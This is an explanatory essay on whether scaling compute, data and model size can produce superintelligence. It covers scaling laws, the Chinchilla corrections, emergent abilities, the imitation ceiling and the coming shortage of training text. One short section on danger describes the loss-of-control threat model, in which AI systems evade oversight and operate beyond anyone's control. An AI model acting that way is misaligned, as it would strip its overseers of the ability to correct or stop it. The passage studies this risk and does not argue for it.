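# Whether scaling data and compute alone can lead to superintelligence, and the research strategies that compete with it

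## What is being scaled, and what would count as superintelligence

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means improving a system by using more computation, more data and a larger model, with little change to the method. It has driven most of the progress in AI over the past decade, and companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the infrastructure it requires. Some researchers expect continued scaling to produce superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people across a very broad range of tasks. Others expect present methods to level off first, in which case superintelligence would require new ideas. To follow this dispute, readers need to know what is being scaled, because a present-day model passes through several stages and developers can scale each one separately.

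### How a present model is made

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Those strengths are the model's parameters, or weights. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that are relevant to one another. The model acquires its knowledge through training rather than having it written in by hand. Training consists of showing the network examples, measuring its error, and adjusting the parameters to reduce that error.

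Developers begin by collecting and cleaning the data. They then pretrain the model on a very large corpus. At every point in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave probability *p* to the piece that actually follows, its penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

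Parameters, data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP) all grow together at this stage. Every piece of data has to pass through the network, so a model with twice the parameters, trained on twice the data, needs roughly four times the compute. The experts estimate that compute for the largest runs has recently grown about fivefold a year, and data 2.5-fold a year. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations.

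Post-training then adapts the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good outputs. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences. For mathematics and programming, it can come from a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. Developers can scale RL by increasing the number and variety of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and the compute used for them.

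RL used to be a small addition to pretraining. There is good evidence that it no longer is, but how much compute it uses relative to pretraining is uncertain. The Safety Report, with evidence up to December 2025, still describes post-training as only moderately compute-intensive. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind analysis, says that over the last year the later stages of training have started to match and overtake general pretraining as the most compute-intensive part of the process. The usual example is OpenAI. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, states that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training and more RL alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has also said that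 firms spend more compute on RL than on pretraining, but *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) points out that he based this on what people say on Twitter.

Inference means running the finished model, normally with its parameters frozen. Older models answered almost at once, whereas "reasoning" models first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The Safety Report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a justification for it. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on coffee. During inference, developers can increase the compute used per answer by having the model write longer chains or make many attempts, from which the system selects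 one. They can also connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a store of notes, to create an agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps with limited supervision.

Better methods lower the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and analysts multiply physical compute by this gain to get "effective compute". Genewein and colleagues put its growth at about tenfold a year, rounded down from 11.25, the product of yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The factor of 3 comes from researchers' work, so anyone who expects superintelligence from another decade of growth in effective compute is assuming a steady supply of new ideas, even if most of them are small.

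### What AGI and superintelligence mean

Neither artificial general intelligence (AGI) nor superintelligence has an agreed definition. The informal definitions in *From AGI to ASI* are the most useful for the scaling question because they require much more of a superintelligence than of an AGI. The paper defines an AGI as a system that performs at about the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Systems such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, do not qualify as either.

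Genewein and colleagues also give a concrete version of the higher bar. The system should reliably beat tens of thousands of experts who work together on a single problem for ten years, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited technology they could meet any standard by first building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

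Behind the informal wording stands a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, named after two of the co-authors:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ ranges over every task that a computer could in principle pose. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler tasks carry more weight. No computer can calculate this sum. The argument uses it only to support the view that intelligence lies on a continuum, where the distance between AGI and superintelligence matters more than the exact position of either.

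Other definitions would classify the same machine differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's classic definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine far better than any individual scientist, but worse than a large research institute, could meet his definition but not DeepMind's. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a system to beat ensembles of experts in every tested family of tasks by a set margin, for example two standard errors, and to show sustained and accelerating self-improvement. By that standard, a system that never improved itself could not be superintelligent, however capable it was, whereas DeepMind's paper treats self-improvement as only one way to reach superintelligence.

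The definition of AGI is no more settled. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" framework grades a system's performance separately from its breadth of ability, and treats autonomy as a further dimension. Another framework scores models across ten cognitive domains. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports its scores as 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, with long-term memory among the weak points. Because abilities are so uneven, the first system to reach the human median in every domain will already be superhuman in many, and two forecasters can give different dates for AGI while agreeing about the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement over timelines to this.

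### What "dangerous" adds

A system is dangerous if it can cause harm on a large scale and its own aims or its users' aims would lead it to do so. High capability alone therefore does not make a system dangerous. When people misuse AI, they supply the aim, and the system needs only the relevant skill. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models, none of them superintelligent, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

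The other case is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The report names three conditions for it: the systems must have sufficient capabilities, including long-term planning and evading oversight; they must tend to use those capabilities harmfully; and people must deploy them in a setting that gives them access and opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely these conditions are to occur together. Scaling most directly affects the first. The second depends on the tendencies a system acquires in training, and the third on decisions by developers and governments, so proof that scaling leads to superintelligence would only partly settle whether it would be dangerous.

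### Three claims about scaling

People who say that scaling is enough may be making any of three claims.

The narrow claim is that more pretraining on more data, with the present recipe, will be enough. One example is the prediction that a model 100 times larger, made in the same way, would transform what AI can do. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, Sutskever thinks another hundredfold increase would make a difference but would not transform capabilities. Genewein and colleagues also write that scaling up pretraining alone is not enough for AGI, let alone superintelligence. They present this as common ground and do not argue for it at length, so their statement is better evidence of opinion in the field than of whether pretraining is enough.

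The broad claim is that more compute across all the known stages (pretraining, RL and inference) is enough, without any new principle of learning. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still holds the hypothesis he set out in a 2017 document about "The Big Blob of Compute", and that it was never specifically about language models. A summary of the interview, *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, lists the ingredients as raw compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, an objective that scales, and numerical stability. In his view, either pretraining or RL can serve as the objective, and clever techniques matter less. His evidence is that RL results in mathematics contests and coding improve with the logarithm of training, so each tenfold increase brings a similar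 gain. The weak point, which the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel had already raised, is that RL has no publicly known scaling law, whereas pretraining had well-known public trends across many orders of magnitude. Companies may have such curves for RL, but outsiders cannot check them.

The indirect claim is that some ideas are missing, but scaling will produce systems able to find them. For example, *From AGI to ASI* suggests that if neural networks trained in the present way prove insufficient, AI systems still short of AGI may speed up the search for something better. One can accept the indirect claim and reject the other two.

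Much of the public argument conflates these claims. Sutskever places the age of scaling between 2020 and 2025, expects an age of research to follow, and told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his firm is "squarely an age of research company". His doubt about ever larger versions of today's models is compatible with Amodei's hypothesis, which has always allowed for RL and other objectives. The two still differ over whether present methods can produce models that generalise as people do, but this difference is much smaller than the slogans suggest.

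Whether scaling is enough also depends on the starting point. Genewein and colleagues ask what happens once AGI exists. In their view, millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence even if no single one rose above human level. But they also report a relatively broad consensus that today's recipe, including RL and longer reasoning, will not reach AGI. On their account, it is plausible that scaling alone could lead from AGI to superintelligence, but doubtful that it could produce AGI.

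### Four routes, and what counts as a new paradigm

*From AGI to ASI* describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence:

- Scaling continues, with more compute, larger models and more data. This is the only route with a historical record to which forecasters can fit a model, although how capability will respond to further increases is unknown.
- Researchers find a different paradigm, with better use of data, compute or energy. Forecasting this is close to impossible.
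- Many AGI systems combine into collectives, as people do in companies and research institutes. Running more copies is straightforward. Whether near-identical copies gain much from dividing up the work is an open question.
- AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, in a repeating loop (recursive improvement).

The routes can run in parallel and strengthen one another. More compute allows larger collectives, which can carry out AI research that may turn up a new paradigm. Companies would also search harder for a new paradigm if scaling stalled. The indirect claim is about this interaction, since it only needs scaling to take AI far enough to make the other routes possible.

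Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, object that this picture treats progress as a race between compute and a list of obstacles, and so neglects the environments in which agents train and work. If each step of a task succeeds with probability δ, a chain of *k* steps succeeds with probability δ^*k* at best. At 0.9 per step, six steps succeed only 53% of the time. They conclude that scaling compute will hit a ceiling without a supply of verifiable real-world signals. Their formula assumes independent steps and no second attempts, so it underestimates the success rate of agents that notice a failure and try again. Their point that more compute does not by itself supply reliable feedback still holds.

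The second route depends on a distinction between an evolution of the present method and a paradigm shift. In an evolution, researchers keep the core (a large transformer, pretrained by prediction and then tuned) and extend it. Genewein and colleagues include in this category continual learning (the ability to acquire lasting skills during use), much longer working memory, and better training for decision-making agents. They think some of these additions will be necessary for AGI. A paradigm shift would bring a completely new architecture or training procedure, perhaps replacing predictive pretraining with RL or using hardware that imitates the spiking of biological neurons.

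There is a theoretical case that evolving current methods could bring AI much closer to superintelligence. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, combines a predictor that considers every computable hypothesis with a planner that acts on the predictions. Pretraining on internet-scale text is arguably a limited approximation of the predictor, and search at inference is arguably a first attempt at the planner. The DeepMind paper finds no fundamental theoretical barrier to this approach, but describes the arguments as neither complete nor conclusive. The known brute-force approximations of AIXI would also need compute to grow very rapidly to produce only linear gains.

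The line between evolution and paradigm shift is blurry. The same authors list explicit world models (internal simulations of how an environment behaves) among possible paradigm shifts, but then discuss integrating them as an evolution. They seem to count as an evolution whatever a large research community is already pursuing with frontier-scale models. A firmer test is whether a change would invalidate training on large, pre-collected datasets, which they mention as a sign that major changes are needed. Whether the broad claim holds depends on where this line is drawn, because the claim rules out new principles of learning. Amodei's side can count continual learning as scaling if it comes as one more stage of training, but the sceptics will have been right that something was missing if it requires a model that learns from its own experience instead of a fixed corpus.

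## 2017–2023: scaling laws and the case that scale would be enough

The belief that scale would be enough grew out of measurements of how a network's error falls as its training data grows. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained leading models for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of data that roughly doubled in size at each step. For each subset, they searched for the best model size and measured the error on examples the network had not seen. The work used about 50 years of graphics-processor time.

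In all four fields the error followed a power law, ε = α·m^β, where *m* is the number of training examples and β is a negative exponent. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope β. The measured slopes were mostly between −0.07 and −0.35, shallower than the −0.5 or −1 suggested by theory. At the slope of about −0.3 measured for speech, ten times the data halves the error. At −0.066, the slope for word-level language models, halving it takes nearly 40,000 times the data.

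Better architectures lowered the line without making it steeper. For example, two quite different kinds of language network had almost the same slope. This suggests that a new architecture is worth a fixed multiple of data, and that further gains come from scaling. Hestness and colleagues therefore recommended scaling as a lower-risk complement to the search for new architectures, which often depended on "unreliable epiphany". They also noted that a method that changed the exponent would bring immense gains, especially in language, but they had found none that did.

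Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew a similar lesson from the history of the field. He argues that general methods that use computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to build their own expert knowledge into a system, which helps for the length of a typical project, but then far more computation becomes available and general methods overtake the hand-built ones. Michael Nielsen, in his notes on the essay, identifies these general methods as search and learning. The essay is often cited in favour of scaling language models, but it supports only the broader preference for methods that improve with compute over methods that rely on human expertise. It leaves open which method that improves with compute will go furthest, and a learning algorithm that nobody has yet invented could fit the lesson as well as a transformer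 does.

### Kaplan's laws, GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave language models their first widely used formulas. The group worked mainly at OpenAI, with guidance from Dario Amodei. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and recorded the loss, which is the average penalty −log *p* per token. The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding it back:

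- L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens
- L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is compute in petaflop-days, each worth 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations

Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. These gains are small, but the trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of levelling off. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent.

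The team also calculated how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and data. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. They noticed that this advice would eventually contradict their own laws, because the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allows for so little data. The two curves cross at around 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 10⁴ petaflop-days (about 10²⁴ operations), give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that at this point a transformer might have extracted all the reliable information in human text. The largest training runs have since used about a hundred times as much compute. The conjecture depended on the recommendation to increase data slowly, which turned out to be wrong.

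OpenAI acted on the scaling laws in the same year with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in the Kaplan study. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

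This result turned an old minority view among neural-network researchers, the scaling hypothesis, into a serious position. It holds that simple units and simple learning algorithms produce intelligence when they have enough varied experience and compute. Supporters argue that a small network lowers its loss by memorising and by learning surface patterns such as spelling and common phrases, but that those gains run out. On a corpus as varied as the internet, only a grasp of the subject would prevent the remaining errors, such as naming the wrong culprit at the end of a detective story. They conclude that if the loss keeps falling, the network must be acquiring that grasp.

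*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a sceptical post written after GPT-3, attributes roughly this argument to the online writers Gwern and bmk, among others, and states its first premise as the claim that loss will keep falling. The post predicted that larger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would more easily produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but little would come of it. Later models have far exceeded that forecast, but developers also changed how they trained them, so their success is a poor test of pretraining alone. The doubt about the argument itself is harder to dismiss, because loss is an average over all tokens. A model can lower it through many small gains in vocabulary and trivia, while a wrong step that ruins a thousand-word proof barely changes it.

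### Chinchilla

Developers followed Kaplan's advice for two years, training most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, however many parameters they had. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this wasted compute. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best division of a budget in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and found the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which gave a curve with a clear minimum. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. All three methods gave nearly the same result, that parameters and data should increase in equal proportion.

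Kaplan's team had reached a different answer partly because of the learning rate, which sets how much a network adjusts at each step. Developers lower it during training, and a run does best when the lowering ends as the data runs out. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all runs, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than a shorter, properly timed run would have reached. Most of their models were also very small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the error as extrapolation from early training, before the models had converged, which biased the conclusions towards large models trained briefly.

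The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable: many different words could reasonably come next. The second term is the cost of having a finite network, since even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal. The third is the cost of having learned from a finite sample in a finite number of steps. The last two together make up the reducible loss, the only part that scaling can remove.

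To test the formula, the group trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and roughly a fifth of the data. The table applies the formula to both models and to a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training data. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so this model would need 100 times Chinchilla's compute. The last column uses constants from a later replication.

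| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Loss with corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 1.89 |

By the formula's estimate, lack of data added almost five times as much to Gopher's loss as lack of size did. For Chinchilla, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. A hundred times the compute lowers the total to about 1.81 and halves the reducible part, to 0.12. This is equivalent to reducing the predictor's uncertainty from a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens to a choice among 6.1, while an ideal predictor would still face 5.4. Halving the reducible part again would take roughly another hundredfold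 increase in compute, if the data and chips for it exist.

Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost all of a large set of benchmarks. It scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a 57-subject exam-style test, and did worse on only four of 62 tasks in the broader BIG-bench collection. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team had also improved the optimiser and Chinchilla's larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test material. The team had only these two large runs to compare, and they saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets than a pure power law implies.

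The constants needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, had no access to the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 and its other two methods supported that figure. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's researchers confirmed the cause. Their fitting program had averaged the errors when it should have summed them, which made it stop too early. Rounding β to 0.28 did further damage. The corrected formula is

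L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected fit supports the practical advice, since it again yields about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains this result by showing that the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows with compute C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it stays nearly constant if α and β are nearly equal. In the corrected fit they are nearly equal, and a hundredfold increase in compute changes the ratio by about a tenth. With the original exponents, it would rise by half.

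The correction matters much more for long-range forecasts because it raises the floor, the loss a perfect predictor would have, from 1.69 to 1.82. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for the model with 100 times Chinchilla's compute, which is slightly below the corrected floor. Both versions fit existing models fairly well, so the data are a much better guide to the loss of the next training run than to the floor.

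Even the next run can be difficult to predict. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Chinchilla's formula fits a full set of runs well but does worse when researchers fit it to small runs and use it to predict larger ones. In tests across a fiftyfold gap in compute, the errors grew with the size of the gap. OpenAI had more success with the simpler task of predicting loss from compute alone. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), shortly after GPT-4's training run began, the company accurately predicted its final loss from models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted the curve L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is compute, so it did not need to predict the loss for every combination of model size and data. Scaling laws of this kind are a good guide for a developer who keeps the training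 method fixed, but they are weaker evidence about what another method, or a much larger run, would achieve.

Training on 20 tokens per parameter is best only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers now train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter, because smaller models cost less to run.

### From loss to ability

A lower loss matters because of the capabilities that come with it. According to the formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 3% below Gopher's, yet its MMLU score was more than seven points higher. That score also exceeded the 63.4% that human forecasters had expected the best model to reach in June 2023. Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated something like this, warning that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in capability.

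In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected cases that seemed to fit this definition, such as multi-digit arithmetic, where scores stayed near zero over a wide range of compute and then rose steeply. If abilities appear this way, a developer could train a model with a dangerous skill that earlier models had shown no sign of.

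Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 70% per token, that rises to 3%, and at 90% it reaches 35%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic, most of the sudden rise disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

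This is a strong reply to the idea that scale brings unexplained leaps, at least for the tasks they examined. It is less reassuring about safety. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a plan that is 90% correct is useless if the missing step is essential. For such tasks, the harsh measure, which gives no partial credit, is the relevant one. Smooth improvement on a finer-grained measure would give researchers warning only if they had chosen the right measure in advance and knew what score corresponds to success. Average loss on internet text is too coarse for that.

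### Epoch's Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu tried to infer a model's ability from its loss without using benchmarks. *The Direct Approach* (2023), which they wrote at Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI, starts from the statistical meaning of reducible loss. It is the average evidence per token that an ideal judge, who knows exactly how people write, would have for telling human text from the model's. This evidence adds up as the judge reads more text.

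If the judge starts at even odds and wants to be nine to one sure, the evidence has to reach ln 9, or about 2.2. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.25 per token with the original constants, so the judge needs about nine tokens. For the model with 100 times the compute, the judge needs about 18. If a model were so good that the judge had to read more than a whole scientific paper, its papers would pass for human ones, and it could presumably do the intellectual work of writing them. Scaling laws give the compute at which this would happen. Barnett and Besiroglu treat that figure as an upper bound, because a model may be able to do the work long before its writing becomes indistinguishable from a person's.

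The bound is extremely loose. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, the reducible loss would have to fall to about 0.0002. If parameters and data grow together, reaching that loss would take roughly 4 × 10⁴⁴ operations under the original Chinchilla constants and about 6 × 10³⁹ under the corrected ones. Besiroglu's own correction thus lowers the estimate by a factor of more than 10,000. Barnett and Besiroglu reach much lower figures by assuming that a human judge is far slower than an ideal one, but how much slower is a guess. With or without that assumption, the method extends a fitted curve many orders of magnitude past any actual training run.

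The Direct Approach also makes assumptions about the text. The scaling laws describe loss on a broad mixture of writing, and scientific papers may follow a different curve. The loss measures how well a model continues what people have written, whereas a model writing its own paper has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Most seriously, a model that perfectly matched the distribution of published papers would report the kind of results that experiments tend to give, and a judge who knew only how scientists write could not fault them even if they were false. The approach is therefore useful for organising uncertainty about compute, but it is a poor basis for a date.

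### Whether a predictor can surpass its sources

A model that became indistinguishable from human writers would only have equalled them. Many people conclude that a system trained to predict human text can at best become as capable as the people who wrote it. If this imitation ceiling exists, the narrow claim that more pretraining is enough for superintelligence is false.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He pointed out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, some web pages list the output of a cryptographic hash function (a scrambling procedure designed to be irreversible) followed by the original input. Whoever made the page only had to run a simple program on the input, but a model predicting the input from the output would have to break the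 function. Similarly, scientists write up an experiment's results after observing them, while a model has to work them out from the methods section. The training objective keeps rewarding improvement even after the model is as clever as a person.

Yudkowsky is right about the objective, which was the weakest part of the ceiling argument. But an objective can reward an ability that training never produces. His hash example shows this, since no language model is likely to learn to reverse a good hash function by reading web pages. Even when training does produce such an ability, it can be hard to elicit, because an excellent predictor asked to continue a mediocre essay will continue it in a mediocre way, however much it knows.

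In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model can outperform the people whose data it was trained on. They took about a billion human games from the website Lichess, removed those with players above a chosen rating, and trained small transformers of 50 million parameters to predict the next character of the game record. The training text didn't include board positions, the rules or players' ratings. To measure the models' strength, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three difficulty levels.

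Their mathematics shows that the ceiling is real for a model that picks moves with the same frequencies as the experts it learned from. Suppose each training example comes from an expert chosen at random, and the model learns the resulting mixture perfectly. Its expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best of them. The model can exceed this limit if its "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most probable option, is lowered. Suppose the players find the best move 40% of the time and spread their errors evenly over six bad ones. A model that copies them exactly also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays their most common move finds it every time, because it is in effect taking a vote in which the players' individual mistakes cancel out.

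The experiment supported this. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions in which a typical player might blunder. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were less varied, and they found that these players chose a narrower range of moves in common positions. In their explanation, a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player is not simply a 2000 player who makes random errors. The 1500 players lack knowledge, and a vote among them cannot supply knowledge that they all lack.

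A predictor can therefore outplay everyone in its data, so the simple version of the imitation ceiling is false. The margin is modest, however, and in this experiment it disappeared as the sources improved. The researchers warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not. Their proofs also assume that the model meets the same kinds of situations in use as in training, which excludes most of what people mean by discovery.

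*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two more ways an imitator can outperform its sources. It can learn from many specialists, each writing mostly about their own subject, and so know more than any one of them. It can also combine different experts' knowledge to answer questions that none of them could, provided the training data are varied enough and include examples of such combinations. Together, these could produce a system with far broader expertise than any individual, which would already be valuable in science. Neither covers the discovery of skills that no source has, which the paper leaves to future work. Chess programs made such discoveries through reinforcement learning. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and far surpassed earlier champion engines.

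## 2022–2026: whether data, chips and power can keep growing

Scaling laws predict how far a model's loss would fall with more parameters, data and compute, but not whether anyone can supply those inputs for long enough. Someone who accepts all the published curves could still doubt that scaling will produce superintelligence, because developers may first run short of text, chips, electricity or money.

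### Text

From 2010 to 2024, the training sets of large language models grew about 2.4-fold a year. Web text grows by only about 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). If both trends continue, developers will eventually be training on all the text worth using.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* when training data would run out. Their 2024 revision starts from the size of Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion web pages. Each page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated a total of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Because much web text is of poor quality, they assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of it without much harm to performance. They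 also assumed that training on the same text several times could be worth as much as training once on up to five times as much text. These adjustments gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

The demand estimate averages two projections, one from past growth in training sets and the other from the compute that developers could afford, assuming Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The median estimate is that demand will reach the whole stock in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. If developers train smaller models on five times as many tokens per parameter, the limit arrives a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ operations.

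The forecast has held up well so far. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, the remaining hundredfold increase will take just under three years, which again gives 2028. Genewein and colleagues, writing in 2026, also expect high-quality text to run out later this decade. That date may be postponed as more compute goes to RL, which doesn't use up web text.

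It is less clear how much developers would lose at that point. If the corrected Chinchilla formula holds that far, the loss of a model trained on 400 trillion tokens would be only about 0.02 above the lowest possible, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. More text of the same kind would then add little to pretraining.

### Ways around the text limit

The simplest way to stretch a limited supply of text is to repeat it. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises their finding that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the gains shrink quickly. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) reports that four passes give a loss about 0.5% higher than fresh text would. These results support repeating data, but they are a weak objection to Villalobos and colleagues, whose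 estimate of the effective stock of text already included repetition.

Better training methods could get more out of each pass over the data. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with as much compute as the models could use. With standard settings, too many passes made the models memorise the training text, and their error on new text rose. The team prevented this by raising weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual level. They also trained several models independently and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of these methods. In a separate test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

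If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold saving postpones the limit by almost two years. But the fivefold estimate is what the saving would approach as models grow ever larger and more numerous, and it comes from a corpus two million times smaller than the effective stock of text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) adds that the best training schedule can require so many sequential steps that training would take too long, however many chips a developer had. Instead of repeating the corpus, a developer can have a model paraphrase it. In the tests of *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), paraphrase beat repetition for small models with little data, but repetition won for larger models with more data, which is the case that matters at the frontier.

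Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video would not prevent a shortage of training data. They estimated the stock of images at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and that of video at 1,350 trillion. At past rates of growth, tripling the total supply would delay a shortage by only about 15 months. Private messages and closed social platforms would add about a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate privacy, and the text is scattered among rival companies. The researchers also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

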